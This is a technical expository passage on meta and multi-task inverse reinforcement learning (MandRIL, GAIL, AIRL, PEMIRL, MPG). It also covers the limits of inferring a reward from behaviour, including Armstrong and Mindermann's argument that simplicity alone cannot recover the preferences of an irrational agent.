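MandRIL did better than the alternatives when it had fewer than ten demonstrations, including on objects that never appeared in training. Learning each reward from scratch worked as well once there were about 20 demonstrations. Two other meta-learning networks, which took the demonstrations as an extra input, did well on the map used for the demonstrations but poorly on the rearranged one.

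The second set of experiments used 1,413 tasks in simulated houses. In about half of them, the agent had to go to an object or a room. In the rest, it had to pick something up and take it somewhere, such as a cup to the bedroom. The agent saw a panorama in which each pixel was labelled with its object type, so it did not have to recognise a cup from its appearance. Xu and colleagues trained on 1,004 tasks and tested on 236 others in the same houses and 173 in new houses. With five demonstrations per task, the success rates were as follows.

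| Method | Pick and place, familiar houses | Navigation, familiar houses | All tasks, familiar houses | All tasks, unseen houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.4% | 8.2% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| IRL after ordinary pre-training | 37.3% | 83.7% | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 77.3% | 82.6% |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0% | 35.3% | 20.7% | 25.3% |

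MandRIL's reported overall scores look too high. Every other method's overall score in familiar houses is about halfway between its scores on the two kinds of task. The same weighting would give MandRIL about 72%, and a similar calculation for unseen houses gives about 80%. Its lead over IRL from scratch would then be about six percentage points in familiar houses and three in unseen ones, instead of the reported twelve and six. MandRIL helped most clearly on the harder pick-and-place tasks, where it led by about ten points in familiar houses and eight in unseen ones.

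Most of the advantage over behaviour cloning comes from IRL itself, since IRL from scratch also did far better than cloning. The agent began each run from a random position, so memorising five paths was of little use. IRL had the layout of the house and could plan a path from anywhere. It also had to calculate a reward for every position, which meant processing about 2,258 views per house on average. Xu and colleagues suggest that the variety of these views explains why learning from scratch was so competitive.

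Ordinary pre-training, which trains one set of weights to do well on average across the training tasks, did worse than no pre-training. In SpriteWorld, the barracks might be the goal in one task and an obstacle in another. A single reward function has to compromise between the two, and the compromise may be a bad starting point for learning either. MandRIL's starting weights only have to make the next few adaptation steps effective. They do not have to work well before adaptation, and the last row of the table shows that they didn't.

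### Other ways to share what tasks have in common

Earlier researchers had put the prior into the model explicitly. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that each task's reward function comes from an unknown distribution shared by all the tasks. The learner starts with beliefs about that distribution, called a hyperprior, and updates them from all the demonstrations together. The tasks can be different jobs, or the same job done by people with different preferences. The result is a probability distribution over possible rewards, which shows how much uncertainty an ambiguous demonstration leaves. However, the calculations quickly become impractical as the number of states grows. A person also has to choose the hyperprior, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf write that "we select" it "ourselves".

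While Xu and colleagues were working on MandRIL, Gleave and Habryka (2018) found a method that needs less computation, which they describe in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They ran maximum-entropy IRL on several tasks at once and added a penalty of ½λ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖², where θᵢ are the reward weights for task *i* and θ̄ is their average across tasks. The penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on each task's weights centred on θ̄, and a larger λ makes the prior narrower.

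They tested it on a grid of 81 squares containing walls, dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One simulated demonstrator liked silver, another liked gold, and a third liked both. The learner had 1,000 demonstrations from two of them and between one and 100 from the third. With the penalty, it recovered a nearly optimal policy in all five runs after two demonstrations from the third. IRL without the other tasks needed at least 50 demonstrations, even in its best run. Combining all the demonstrations as if the demonstrators shared one reward worked for the one who liked both metals but failed for the other two.

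The grid had the same layout in every task, and the learner inferred a separate reward for each square. It could therefore learn that a particular square contained lava without learning to recognise lava elsewhere, which made this an easier test than SpriteWorld's rearranged maps. With few demonstrations, the results also depended on the strength of the prior, λ. They were reliable at λ = 0.1 but erratic at λ = 0.01 and λ = 1. Gleave and Habryka suspect that the strongest penalty made the learner too sensitive to the other tasks' recordings. By 20 demonstrations, all three settings performed nearly optimally.

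This penalty is hard to apply to neural networks, because a small change in some weights can alter the reward greatly while a large change in others barely affects it. Gleave and Habryka therefore also tried meta-learning the starting weights for adversarial IRL, which can learn from simulated trials without knowing the dynamics. In their test, a car in a valley had to reach the correct one of two flags on opposite hills. When the correct flag changed sides between runs and only its colour identified it, ordinary adversarial IRL could not reliably find a good policy even with 100 demonstrations. Meta-learning also failed, because it relies on the inner steps of adversarial IRL making progress.

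### What the choice of training tasks specifies

The demonstrations in SpriteWorld came from a program with a hand-written cost function. The function assigned a cost of 8 to entering an obstacle, 2 to a grass square and 1 to a dirt square, so the program would cross several extra squares of dirt to avoid an obstacle. Every training task had one object to reach and two to avoid. After 1,000 such tasks, a new demonstration mainly has to show which object is the goal. MandRIL can learn the preference for dirt and the danger of the other objects from the training tasks, whose costs the researchers set.

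This is useful if the new user has the same preferences. A user who likes walking on grass, or wants the agent to visit all three objects, would probably have to give many more demonstrations to overcome what the network had learned. The designer no longer has to write a reward function for the new task, but still decides which rewards will be easy to infer.

Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar choice when they trained simulated robots to infer a target speed from a recording still in progress. Their method uses an explicit penalty for moving away from a learned starting point. A two-legged "half-cheetah" matched the demonstrator after seeing 40% of the recording, compared with over 90% without the penalty. The 50 training tasks had target speeds between 0 and 3. The test speeds were between 1.5 and 2, well inside that range, where a prior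 should help most.

Learning from a wider range of tasks can separate what people always want from what they want only in one task. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) assumed that a household robot's reward has two parts. One is specific to the task, such as mopping the floor, and the designer can write it by hand. The other applies to every task and includes things like handling fragile objects carefully and closing cupboard doors. In experiments with simulated robot arms, they used moving at a certain speed as a simple stand-in for the second part, and tried to learn it from the arms' demonstrations.

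When they learned this reward from a single task, the agent that trained alongside it acquired the right speed, but a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward did not, even in the same task. When they used just one type of task, a new agent reached 82–93% of the intended speed on that type but only 20–50% on four other types. Training on varied tasks together produced a reward that transferred, because the desired speed is the same in all the tasks while other details change. The reward would also pick up an accidental regularity. If every demonstrator happened to use the left-hand cupboard, the learner would have no reason to treat that as less important than closing the door.

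Variety also has to occur in the right places. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that many people's behaviour combines a few shared patterns in different proportions. Suppose commuters differ in how much they care about speed and price, and only people in a hurry use a certain station. Their trips show how speed affects choices there but reveal little about the effect of price. If another line closes and thrifty commuters have to use that station, more recordings of hurried commuters will not help predict what the thrifty ones will do.

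Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting observations from the tasks that provided most of the information about one pattern in certain states. Errors about that pattern grew more than when they deleted the same number of observations without targeting it. They also simulated 128 tasks in each of three environments and compared the inferred rewards with the true ones in states that a task's own demonstrations had not covered. The correlations were 0.53 to 0.88 for their method and 0.18 to 0.74 for learning each task separately. Their method was up to 13 times faster than a similar method that treats tasks separately, because it plans once for each shared pattern instead of once for each task. All the data were synthetic, so it is still unclear how well a few shared patterns describe real people.

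Meta-IRL usually requires access to the environments of the training tasks as well as the recordings. A company might have recordings of robots cleaning hundreds of homes but be unable to send a new robot to those homes. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) avoids this requirement by using recordings of other tasks and letting the agent practise only on the new one. The first part of its reward is a network's estimate of whether an action fits the demonstrated task, which the network learns by comparing actions from the same task and from different tasks. The second part rewards the agent for getting closer to states that the demonstrator visited, which guides the agent when it strays.

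On nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, this method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average. PEMIRL, a meta-IRL method that can learn without a known model of the dynamics, averaged 11.0%. Liu and Zhang attribute its low score to how much of a fixed training budget meta-training uses. The comparison favors their method, which practices only on the one new task, whereas meta-training is worthwhile when there are many new tasks to learn afterwards.

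## PEMIRL: copied policies and inferred rewards when the environment changes

MandRIL requires the environment's dynamics in advance and training demonstrations sorted by task. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, removed both requirements with PEMIRL (Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning). They also ran an unusually direct test of the main argument for inferring rewards, in which they moved a barrier in a maze after a single demonstration and compared copied policies with new policies trained on the inferred reward. PEMIRL builds on adversarial imitation, in which an agent learns by training against a classifier.

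### Training against a classifier

Maximum-entropy IRL has to find the best policy for every reward function it considers. If the dynamics are unknown, each of these searches is a full round of reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a learner that only needs to imitate should pay this cost. Their alternative, known as GAIL, works with a policy's occupancy measure:

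ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

This is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. A policy's expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a)R(s, a), so two policies with the same ρ have the same expected return under any reward function. Abbeel and Ng matched the totals of a few chosen features, whereas matching ρ covers every state and action. Ho and Ermon proved that maximum-entropy IRL with no restrictions on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning, gives a policy with exactly the demonstrator's ρ. A learner can therefore aim for that ρ directly, which GAIL does by repeating three steps.

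1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program records its states and actions.
2. A classifier D(s, a) learns to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the agent's. Its output is near 1 for pairs typical of the demonstrator and near 0 for pairs typical of the agent.
3. A reinforcement learning step changes the policy, using a reward that is higher where D is higher.

The best possible classifier outputs ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ_E belongs to the demonstrator and ρ_π to the agent. Suppose again that commuters take the toll road on 70% of trips and the free road on 30%, and that the agent starts by choosing each road half the time. The classifier's output is 0.7/1.2, or about 0.58, for the toll road and 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38, for the free road, so the agent learns to take the toll road more often. Once the agent takes the toll road on 70% of trips, the output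 is 0.5 for both roads.

Cloning compares actions only in states that the demonstrator visited. GAIL also uses the states that the agent itself reaches, so a van that drifts onto the verge gets a low reward there. Unlike DAgger, GAIL does not need the demonstrator to label those states. On a simulated humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance, while GAIL matched the demonstrator at every dataset size that Ho and Ermon tried. But GAIL needed about as much trial and error as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true reward.

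### Reading a reward out of the classifier

GAIL's classifier is a poor reward function to keep. As Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, a perfectly trained one outputs 0.5 everywhere, like the classifier for the commuters. Their method, AIRL, gives the classifier a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

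Only f has to be learned, because π is already known. When the agent matches the demonstrator, D is ½, so exp f(s, a) equals the demonstrator's probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. f is then the same kind of log-probability reward that behaviour cloning implies, so it only restates the policy and may fail when conditions change.

The difficulty comes from reward shaping. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* does not change the optimal policy, for any function Φ of the state. Along an endless path, each Φ after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the discounted additions sum to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every path that starts at *s₀*.

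The additions can stop cancelling if the learner attaches them to actions and the dynamics then change. Suppose a wall in a maze has a gap on the left, and Φ is minus the number of steps to the goal. Ignoring discounting, a step left from the start adds 1 to the reward because it brings the agent one step closer to the goal, and a step right subtracts 1. If the gap moves to the right, the learned reward is still higher for going left, so the agent heads for a dead end.

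Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h can absorb the shaping, and the designer keeps only g, which then provably equals the true reward plus a constant. The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the environment is deterministic, and that training reaches its optimum with a demonstrator who behaves as the maximum-entropy model assumes. The constant is harmless if all runs last equally long. If a run ends when the agent reaches the goal, a positive constant rewards the agent for delaying.

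The proof also requires every state to be linked to every other, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. Consider an agent on a chessboard that must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. From any square it can reach only squares of the opposite colour, so no chain links black squares to white ones. A learner could add the discount factor γ to the reward of every black square and subtract 1 from that of every white square without changing the best route. If the agent later became able to stand still, the altered rewards would give it a reason to stop on a black square. This problem does not arise if the agent could already stand still during the demonstrations.

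In one test, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3. The policy copied by GAIL scored −58.8, and one trained on the true reward scored 315.5. But a state-only reward cannot penalize effort, for example. On the half-cheetah with unchanged dynamics, AIRL scored 891.9 with the state-only restriction and 1,839.8 without it. Collecting demonstrations under several different dynamics can also yield a transferable reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing those dynamics so that fewer demonstrations are needed.

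### Adding a hidden task variable

AIRL learns one reward function from its demonstrations, so if they come from different tasks, it learns an average. PEMIRL adds an inference network q(m | τ), which takes a single demonstration τ and outputs a probability distribution over the context variable *m*, a short list of numbers that represents the task. In a maze, for example, *m* could encode the position of the goal. The reward function and the policy both take *m* as an extra input.

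During training, the program samples a demonstration, infers *m* from it and runs the policy with that *m*. A classifier of AIRL's form then compares the agent's behaviour with demonstrations, using the *m* inferred for each. For a new task, the inference network needs one demonstration to infer *m*. The user can then run the existing policy with the inferred *m* or train a new policy on the reward function with the same *m*.

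Nothing so far forces the reward function to use *m*. Yu and colleagues therefore add a term for the mutual information between *m* and the agent's behaviour:

I(m; τ) = E[log p(m | τ) − log p(m)]

Suppose an ant must run forwards in half the tasks and backwards in the other half, and *m* has one value for each direction. If the behaviour always reveals *m*, the mutual information is log 1 − log ½, or about 0.69. If the ant runs the same way whatever *m* is, the mutual information is zero. The true p(m | τ) is unknown, so the inference network approximates it. The policy acts with a given *m*, the network estimates *m* from the resulting behaviour, and training adjusts the network and the reward function to make this estimate more accurate. In a maze test, removing the mutual information term lowered the score from −14.13 to −39.24.

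Duan and colleagues' block-stacking network needs pairs of recordings known to show the same task. PEMIRL doesn't need these labels, which makes data easier to collect, but without them the training data doesn't indicate which differences between recordings are differences in the task. If some demonstrators cut corners and others took them wide, *m* might encode cornering style as well as the goal.

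*SMILe*, a related method published the same year by Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, uses a set of demonstrations of one task as the context. They tested it on a half-cheetah that had to run at the speed demonstrated. With four training demonstrations per task, SMILe missed the target speed by 0.18 on average, while a cloned policy that used the same kind of context missed it by 0.93. Even with 64 full demonstrations per task, the cloned policy was off by 0.34. SMILe did about as well when the demonstrations left out the demonstrator's actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute the success of such methods to matching the states and actions that the demonstrator visits, not to recovering the demonstrator's reward.

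*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classes SMILe and PEMIRL as context-based meta-IRL methods. MandRIL instead changes the reward network's weights for each new task.

### Moving the barrier

Yu and colleagues first tested PEMIRL with unchanged dynamics on a maze, an ant and two simulated robot arms, one sweeping an object to a target and the other pushing a mug. Apart from the ant, each had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks with different goals. The main comparison was with meta-imitation, which infers *m* from one demonstration and clones the actions. In the maze, meta-imitation had an average return of −6.68, against −7.37 for PEMIRL's policy and −5.21 for the demonstrator. The difference between the two methods is well within the variation between runs.

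On the ant task, cloning scored 218.53 and PEMIRL scored 846.18. Meta-InfoGAIL, which adds a GAIL-style classifier but doesn't recover a reward, scored 871.93. As in the SMILe experiments, the advantage over cloning came from adversarial training. An agent gains little from also having a reward function if the environment stays the same.

Yu and colleagues then repeated two of Fu and colleagues' tests. In one, they gave the agent a demonstration of a new goal in the maze and moved the barrier to the other side. In the other, they disabled and shortened the ant's front legs. The returns were as follows.

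| What the agent used | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from meta-imitation | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Policy from Meta-InfoGAIL | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| PEMIRL's own policy | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| New policy, trained on AIRL's reward | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| New policy, trained on Meta-InfoGAIL's classifier | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| New policy, trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
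| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |

PEMIRL's policy failed as badly as the others because it still headed for the side where the gap used to be. PEMIRL's reward function came from the same training run and demonstration, but a new policy trained on that reward made up more than four-fifths of the difference in score between meta-imitation and the expert. On the ant, the new policy scored slightly less than half as much as the expert. It turned the ant towards the demonstrated direction and moved it using its two working legs.

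The maze score may be partly due to luck. In further runs of the same test, PEMIRL scored −10.58, −14.13 and −15.41 when *m* had one, three and five numbers, respectively. The best score came with one number, even though the true task had three dimensions. All three scores are still far better than those of the copied policies.

### What the retrained agent had that the copies did not

Unlike the copied policies, the new policies had millions of steps of trial and error in the changed environment. Training on PEMIRL's reward took 5.4 million steps in the maze and 18 million for the ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million using the true reward. At 20 steps a second, 18 million steps would take a physical robot more than ten days without a break. An inferred reward would not help a robot cope with a moved barrier on its first attempt unless the robot also had a model of the new surroundings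 and could plan.

The two other retrained agents show that practice alone was not enough. But they had little to learn from, since AIRL had averaged over all the goals and Meta-InfoGAIL's classifier tends to give the same output everywhere. A harder comparison would be an agent rewarded for approaching the place where the demonstration ended. Every task in this maze consists of reaching a point, so that rule would probably do about as well as PEMIRL. PEMIRL's achievement is extracting such a rule from unlabelled recordings.

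The demonstrations also suited the method. They came from programs trained on the true reward with the same reinforcement learning algorithm that later trained the new policies. The training demonstrations went round the barrier on the same side, so they might also suggest a reward for being on that side. The behavioural model helps to rule this out, since a demonstrator rewarded for being there would linger. This inference is less reliable with human demonstrators, who might linger for many other reasons.

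All the tasks in each experiment also came from one family. In the maze, the goal moved but the reward was always based on distance to it, so after 100 training tasks a demonstration only had to show where the goal was. The ant had only two tasks, running forwards and running backwards, so its experiment tested a change to the legs but not new goals. Neither experiment shows what PEMIRL would infer from a demonstration of something other than reaching a place or running in a direction.

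### Taxi drivers and Arctic ships

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extended PEMIRL to large populations. The complexity of modelling every interaction grows exponentially with the number of agents. A mean-field game avoids this by assuming that each agent responds only to how the whole population is distributed over states. In one simulated example, people choose between going out and social distancing during an epidemic, and their risk depends on how many others are infected. Chen and colleagues generated the demonstrations from several reward functions, so that there were differences for the hidden variable to capture. Their method reproduced the demonstrators' behaviour more closely than two earlier methods that assume everyone has the same reward function.

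They also applied the method to a month of New York taxi records from part of Queens, assuming two types of driver. Under various price limits, the learned policy gave drivers an average profit 2.3–3.4% higher than an earlier economic model did, while serving 0.4–0.7% fewer passengers than in the original records. However, they calculated these profits with a reward function based on the same two-type assumption, so the result doesn't establish that real drivers fall into these two types or that they would earn more.

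In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) tested whether modelling real behaviour requires a hidden variable. They used 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic over nine shipping seasons. The state included ice, wind, waves, the ship's position relative to its destination, and facts about the ship. They compared a linear maximum-entropy reward, AIRL, and PEMIRL with a separate context for each ship. AIRL and PEMIRL had the same network design and training budget, so any difference in their results would come from the hidden variable.

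The test used 41 ships absent from training, and PEMIRL inferred each ship's context from three of its voyages. AIRL's score for predicting the ships' moves was 50.9% better than the linear model's, but adding the hidden variable made the score 16.5% worse. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues found that the routes and conditions already in the data explained most of the differences between ships. A captain who keeps away from thick ice may simply sail where the ice is thicker. If researchers had compared PEMIRL only with the linear model, they would have seen an improvement and might have credited it to hidden preferences.

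The results also depended on the choice of measure, because a reward function that predicts individual moves well can still produce unrealistic complete routes. New agents trained on the AIRL and PEMIRL rewards reached their destinations equally often, in about 59% of runs. But when Vaidheeswaran and colleagues generated complete routes from each model, those from AIRL and PEMIRL were 12 to 14 times too long. The linear model was the worst at predicting individual moves but produced the most realistic routes, at 0.77 times the correct length.

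### Practising only on the new task

PEMIRL has to practise in the environments of its training tasks. Liu and Zhang's method from July 2026, MPG (Multitask discriminator Proximity-Guided IRL), avoids this. Its two-part reward for a move from *s* to *s′* is

d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

where d estimates whether the action fits the demonstrated task, p estimates how far a state is from those the demonstrator visited, and λ is a weight. To learn p, the program sets it to zero at the demonstrated states and makes it as large as possible elsewhere, subject to the limit p(s) ≤ p(s′) + ζ for every move the agent has made. If the shortest known way back takes three steps, the limit caps p at 3ζ, and training pushes it up to that cap.

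Apart from discounting, the second part of this reward is a shaping term with Φ = −λp. For a fixed p, it would therefore not change the best policy, so d alone would determine what the agent should do.

MPG's success rate averaged 81.2% across nine tasks, 24.7 percentage points above the average for the best of nine other methods on each task. It came first on eight of the tasks, but its results varied widely. It opened a door in 97.0% of attempts and locked one in 57.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±31.8 points for locking. These tests used between two and 25 demonstrations of the new task. With 200 demonstrations, MPG averaged 85% on five tasks, compared with 70% for a group of standard imitation methods.

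PEMIRL's 11.0% in the same comparison is weak evidence of how it would do under better conditions. Besides the fixed training budget, it had recordings of only three other tasks in the maze and block-stacking tests, compared with 100 in its original experiments. Liu and Zhang also pretrained the other methods' policies by cloning the demonstrations, which they could not do for PEMIRL because its policy depends on the inferred context.

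MPG also lacks one of the main benefits of inferring a reward. Its reward function changes along with the policy during training, and Liu and Zhang acknowledge that nobody can reuse it to train a new policy from scratch. If someone moved the barrier after training, the agent would have to practise again and learn a new reward function along with a new route.

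## What can be inferred from a demonstrator who makes mistakes

MandRIL, PEMIRL and the route planners all assume that the demonstrator acts well, or at least chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but people do not always do so. Someone on a diet may eat cake every evening and regret it the next morning. A learner that assumes this person chooses well will conclude that they want cake more than they want to lose weight. To avoid this mistake, the learner has to infer both what the person wants and how their behaviour falls short of it from the same recordings.

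Even a demonstrator who never makes a mistake leaves some of the reward function open. That problem is milder, and researchers understand it well.

### What a flawless demonstrator leaves open

Suppose a person leaving the office can go straight home or stop at a bakery on the way. Let r₁ be the reward for going to the bakery, r₂ the reward for going home from there, and r₃ the reward for going straight home. The bakery route is better than the direct one by

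r₁ + γr₂ − r₃

The three rewards affect the person's choice at the office only through this gap. Multiplying all three by the same positive number doesn't change the gap's sign. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, a term that AIRL is designed to separate from the true reward. This changes the individual rewards but not the gap.

If γ = 0.9 and Φ is 10 at the bakery and 0 elsewhere, shaping adds 9 to r₁ and subtracts 10 from r₂.

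| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Office to bakery (r₁) | 1 | 10 |
| Bakery to home (r₂) | 1 | −9 |
| Office straight home (r₃) | 2 | 2 |
| Gap if γ = 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Gap if γ = 0.88 | −0.12 | 0.08 |

A person with the original reward mildly enjoys both legs of the trip, while a person with the shaped reward loves arriving at the bakery and hates leaving it. If γ = 0.9, nobody could tell these two people apart by watching them.

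*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of positive rescaling, potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

The behavioural model determines how much of this a learner can recover. As with the commuters' choice of road, a learner that assumes an optimal demonstrator can infer only the sign of the gap, while one that uses the maximum-entropy model can also infer its size from the proportion of trips. Under the maximum-entropy model, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the dynamics and the discount factor γ stay the same. If either changes, the ambiguity can matter, as in the last row of the table, where a small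 change in γ makes the bakery route better under the shaped reward but not under the original.

### Watching the same person in another environment

Observations from a second environment can rule out the shaped reward, which is the idea behind the 2021 result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch. Suppose the person stops at the bakery on 47.5% of trips. Under the maximum-entropy model, the gap is ln(0.475/0.525), or about −0.1. Then suppose roadworks divert half of the people who set out for the bakery straight home. The person knows this and sets out for the bakery on only 36.6% of trips, which implies a gap of about −0.55. Someone who sets out for the bakery is now half as likely to make the second leg, so the new gap is r₁ + 0.45r₂ − r₃. Subtracting this from the original gap gives 0.45r₂ = 0.45, so r₂ = 1. The observations still can't rule out a constant added to both r₁ and r₃, but this makes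 no difference to someone who leaves the office exactly once.

A second environment is not always available, and more than one reward function may then fit the evidence. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the option whose worst-case loss across all of these reward functions is smallest. Most existing methods pick one of the functions arbitrarily and plan as if it were the true one.

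Suppose a learner has seen only ordinary trips and must advise the person during the roadworks. If every reward is between −3 and 3, the new gap could be anywhere from −1.45 to 1.25. Always recommending the direct route could lose up to 1.25, and always recommending the bakery up to 1.45. Choosing at random, with a 46% chance of recommending the bakery, limits the worst average loss to 0.67. Lazzati and Metelli use this remaining loss to measure how uninformative the demonstrations are for this task. If a loss of 0.67 is too large, the learner needs more evidence.

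This guarantee requires the true reward function to be in the set. Whether it is depends on the behavioural model.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer if it does not know how rational the demonstrator is. They represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. A fully rational planner outputs the best policy for R. A planner that includes a weakness for cake outputs a policy of eating cake even if R rewards health more.

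*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* makes the problem as easy as possible by assuming that the learner knows the environment and the person's entire policy π. The learner only has to find the right pair of planner p and reward function R among those for which p(R) = π.

Every reward function R can be paired with a planner p that produces the demonstrator's policy π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π for any R. The demonstrator's behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

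The following five pairs fit the dieter's behaviour equally well. Each is listed with what a helper would do to maximise the pair's reward function.

| Reward function | Planner | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Health matters more than cake | Sensible, but gives in when cake is in sight | Keep cake out of the house |
| Cake matters more than health | Fully rational | Buy more cake |
| Zero for everything | Ignores the reward and outputs π | Anything at all |
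| 1 for whatever the person does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Keep the person's behaviour exactly as it is |
| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop the person from doing whatever they would have done |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate because anyone could construct them for any policy without learning anything about the person. The final pair comes from negating both parts of the greedy one, where the negative of a planner p is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs cancel, so negating both parts of any pair leaves the behaviour unchanged. For example, someone who wants to be healthy and mostly succeeds behaves exactly like someone who wants to be ill and mostly fails.

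More recordings would not help, because the policy π already covers what the person would do in every situation, including what they would say. Telling a friend "I wish I hadn't eaten that" is also an action, and for any reward function, some planner produces it.

A helper that has to act without knowing the demonstrator's reward function could do very badly. Its regret is the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy it follows. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and co-authors to show that, whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

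Let R be a reward function for which the difference D between the best and worst policies is as large as it can be. The person's behaviour fits both R and −R. If the helper's policy falls x short of the best one under R, it is D − x better than the worst. The worst policy under R is the best under −R, so the helper's regret under −R is D − x. Either x or D − x must be at least D/2, so the helper's regret is at least D/2 under R or −R. This is Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case calculation, applied to a set that contains every possible reward function.

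### Why Occam's razor does not help

Impossibility results of this kind usually stop being a problem once the learner favors simple explanations. Past sunrises cannot prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, but "it rises every day" is simpler than "it rises every day until tomorrow". One might hope to rule out strange planners in the same way.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity K.

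1. Given any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour, a program can produce the policy by applying p to R. This takes only a little extra code, so K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant.
2. Given the policy, a program can build any of the degenerate pairs with a little more code. For example, the reward function for the greedy planner takes one line: return 1 if the action is the one that π takes, and 0 otherwise. The complexity of a degenerate pair is therefore at most K(π) plus a small constant.

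So no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the degenerate ones. Negating both parts of the true pair also takes very little code, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

The true pair is probably much longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already specifies what people paid, but the true pair must also specify how much of that price was a mistake.

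Observers also disagree about what counts as a mistake. One might call the dieter's slice of birthday cake a lapse, and another a sensible exception. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, participants disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Any account of the dieter must include answers to such questions, and each answer makes the program longer.

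This last part is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann could not prove it because they have no formal definition of a reasonable pair, and they point out that such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

### Testing the argument

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language where the single character "0" stands for the true pair of planner and reward function, that pair is the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore covers only languages in which operations such as negating a reward function take little code. Which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open question.

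The small constants also matter. A common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so ten bits change it by a factor of about a thousand. If the true pair were only slightly longer than the degenerate ones, the choice of language could decide which was more probable. But to favour the true pair, somebody would have to choose a language that makes human ideas about mistakes easy to express, and that choice would supply the assumption that simplicity was meant to replace.

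Changing the measure of complexity doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that versions of the degenerate pairs stay simple when the measure also counts running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, as some people have suggested, rules out the three degenerate pairs, but a learner could still use one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

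A more serious objection is that people infer goals from flawed behaviour all the time. Most of us would guess that the dieter wants to lose weight. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too. If people agree on such guesses, they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they cannot have learned these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions and conclude that a machine needs some as well.

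The reply explains the agreement, but it also makes the problem look more manageable, because a machine could start from the assumptions people already share instead of having to discover the right ones from nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data. Still, people can share a wrong assumption, so their agreement about the dieter doesn't prove that they have understood the dieter.

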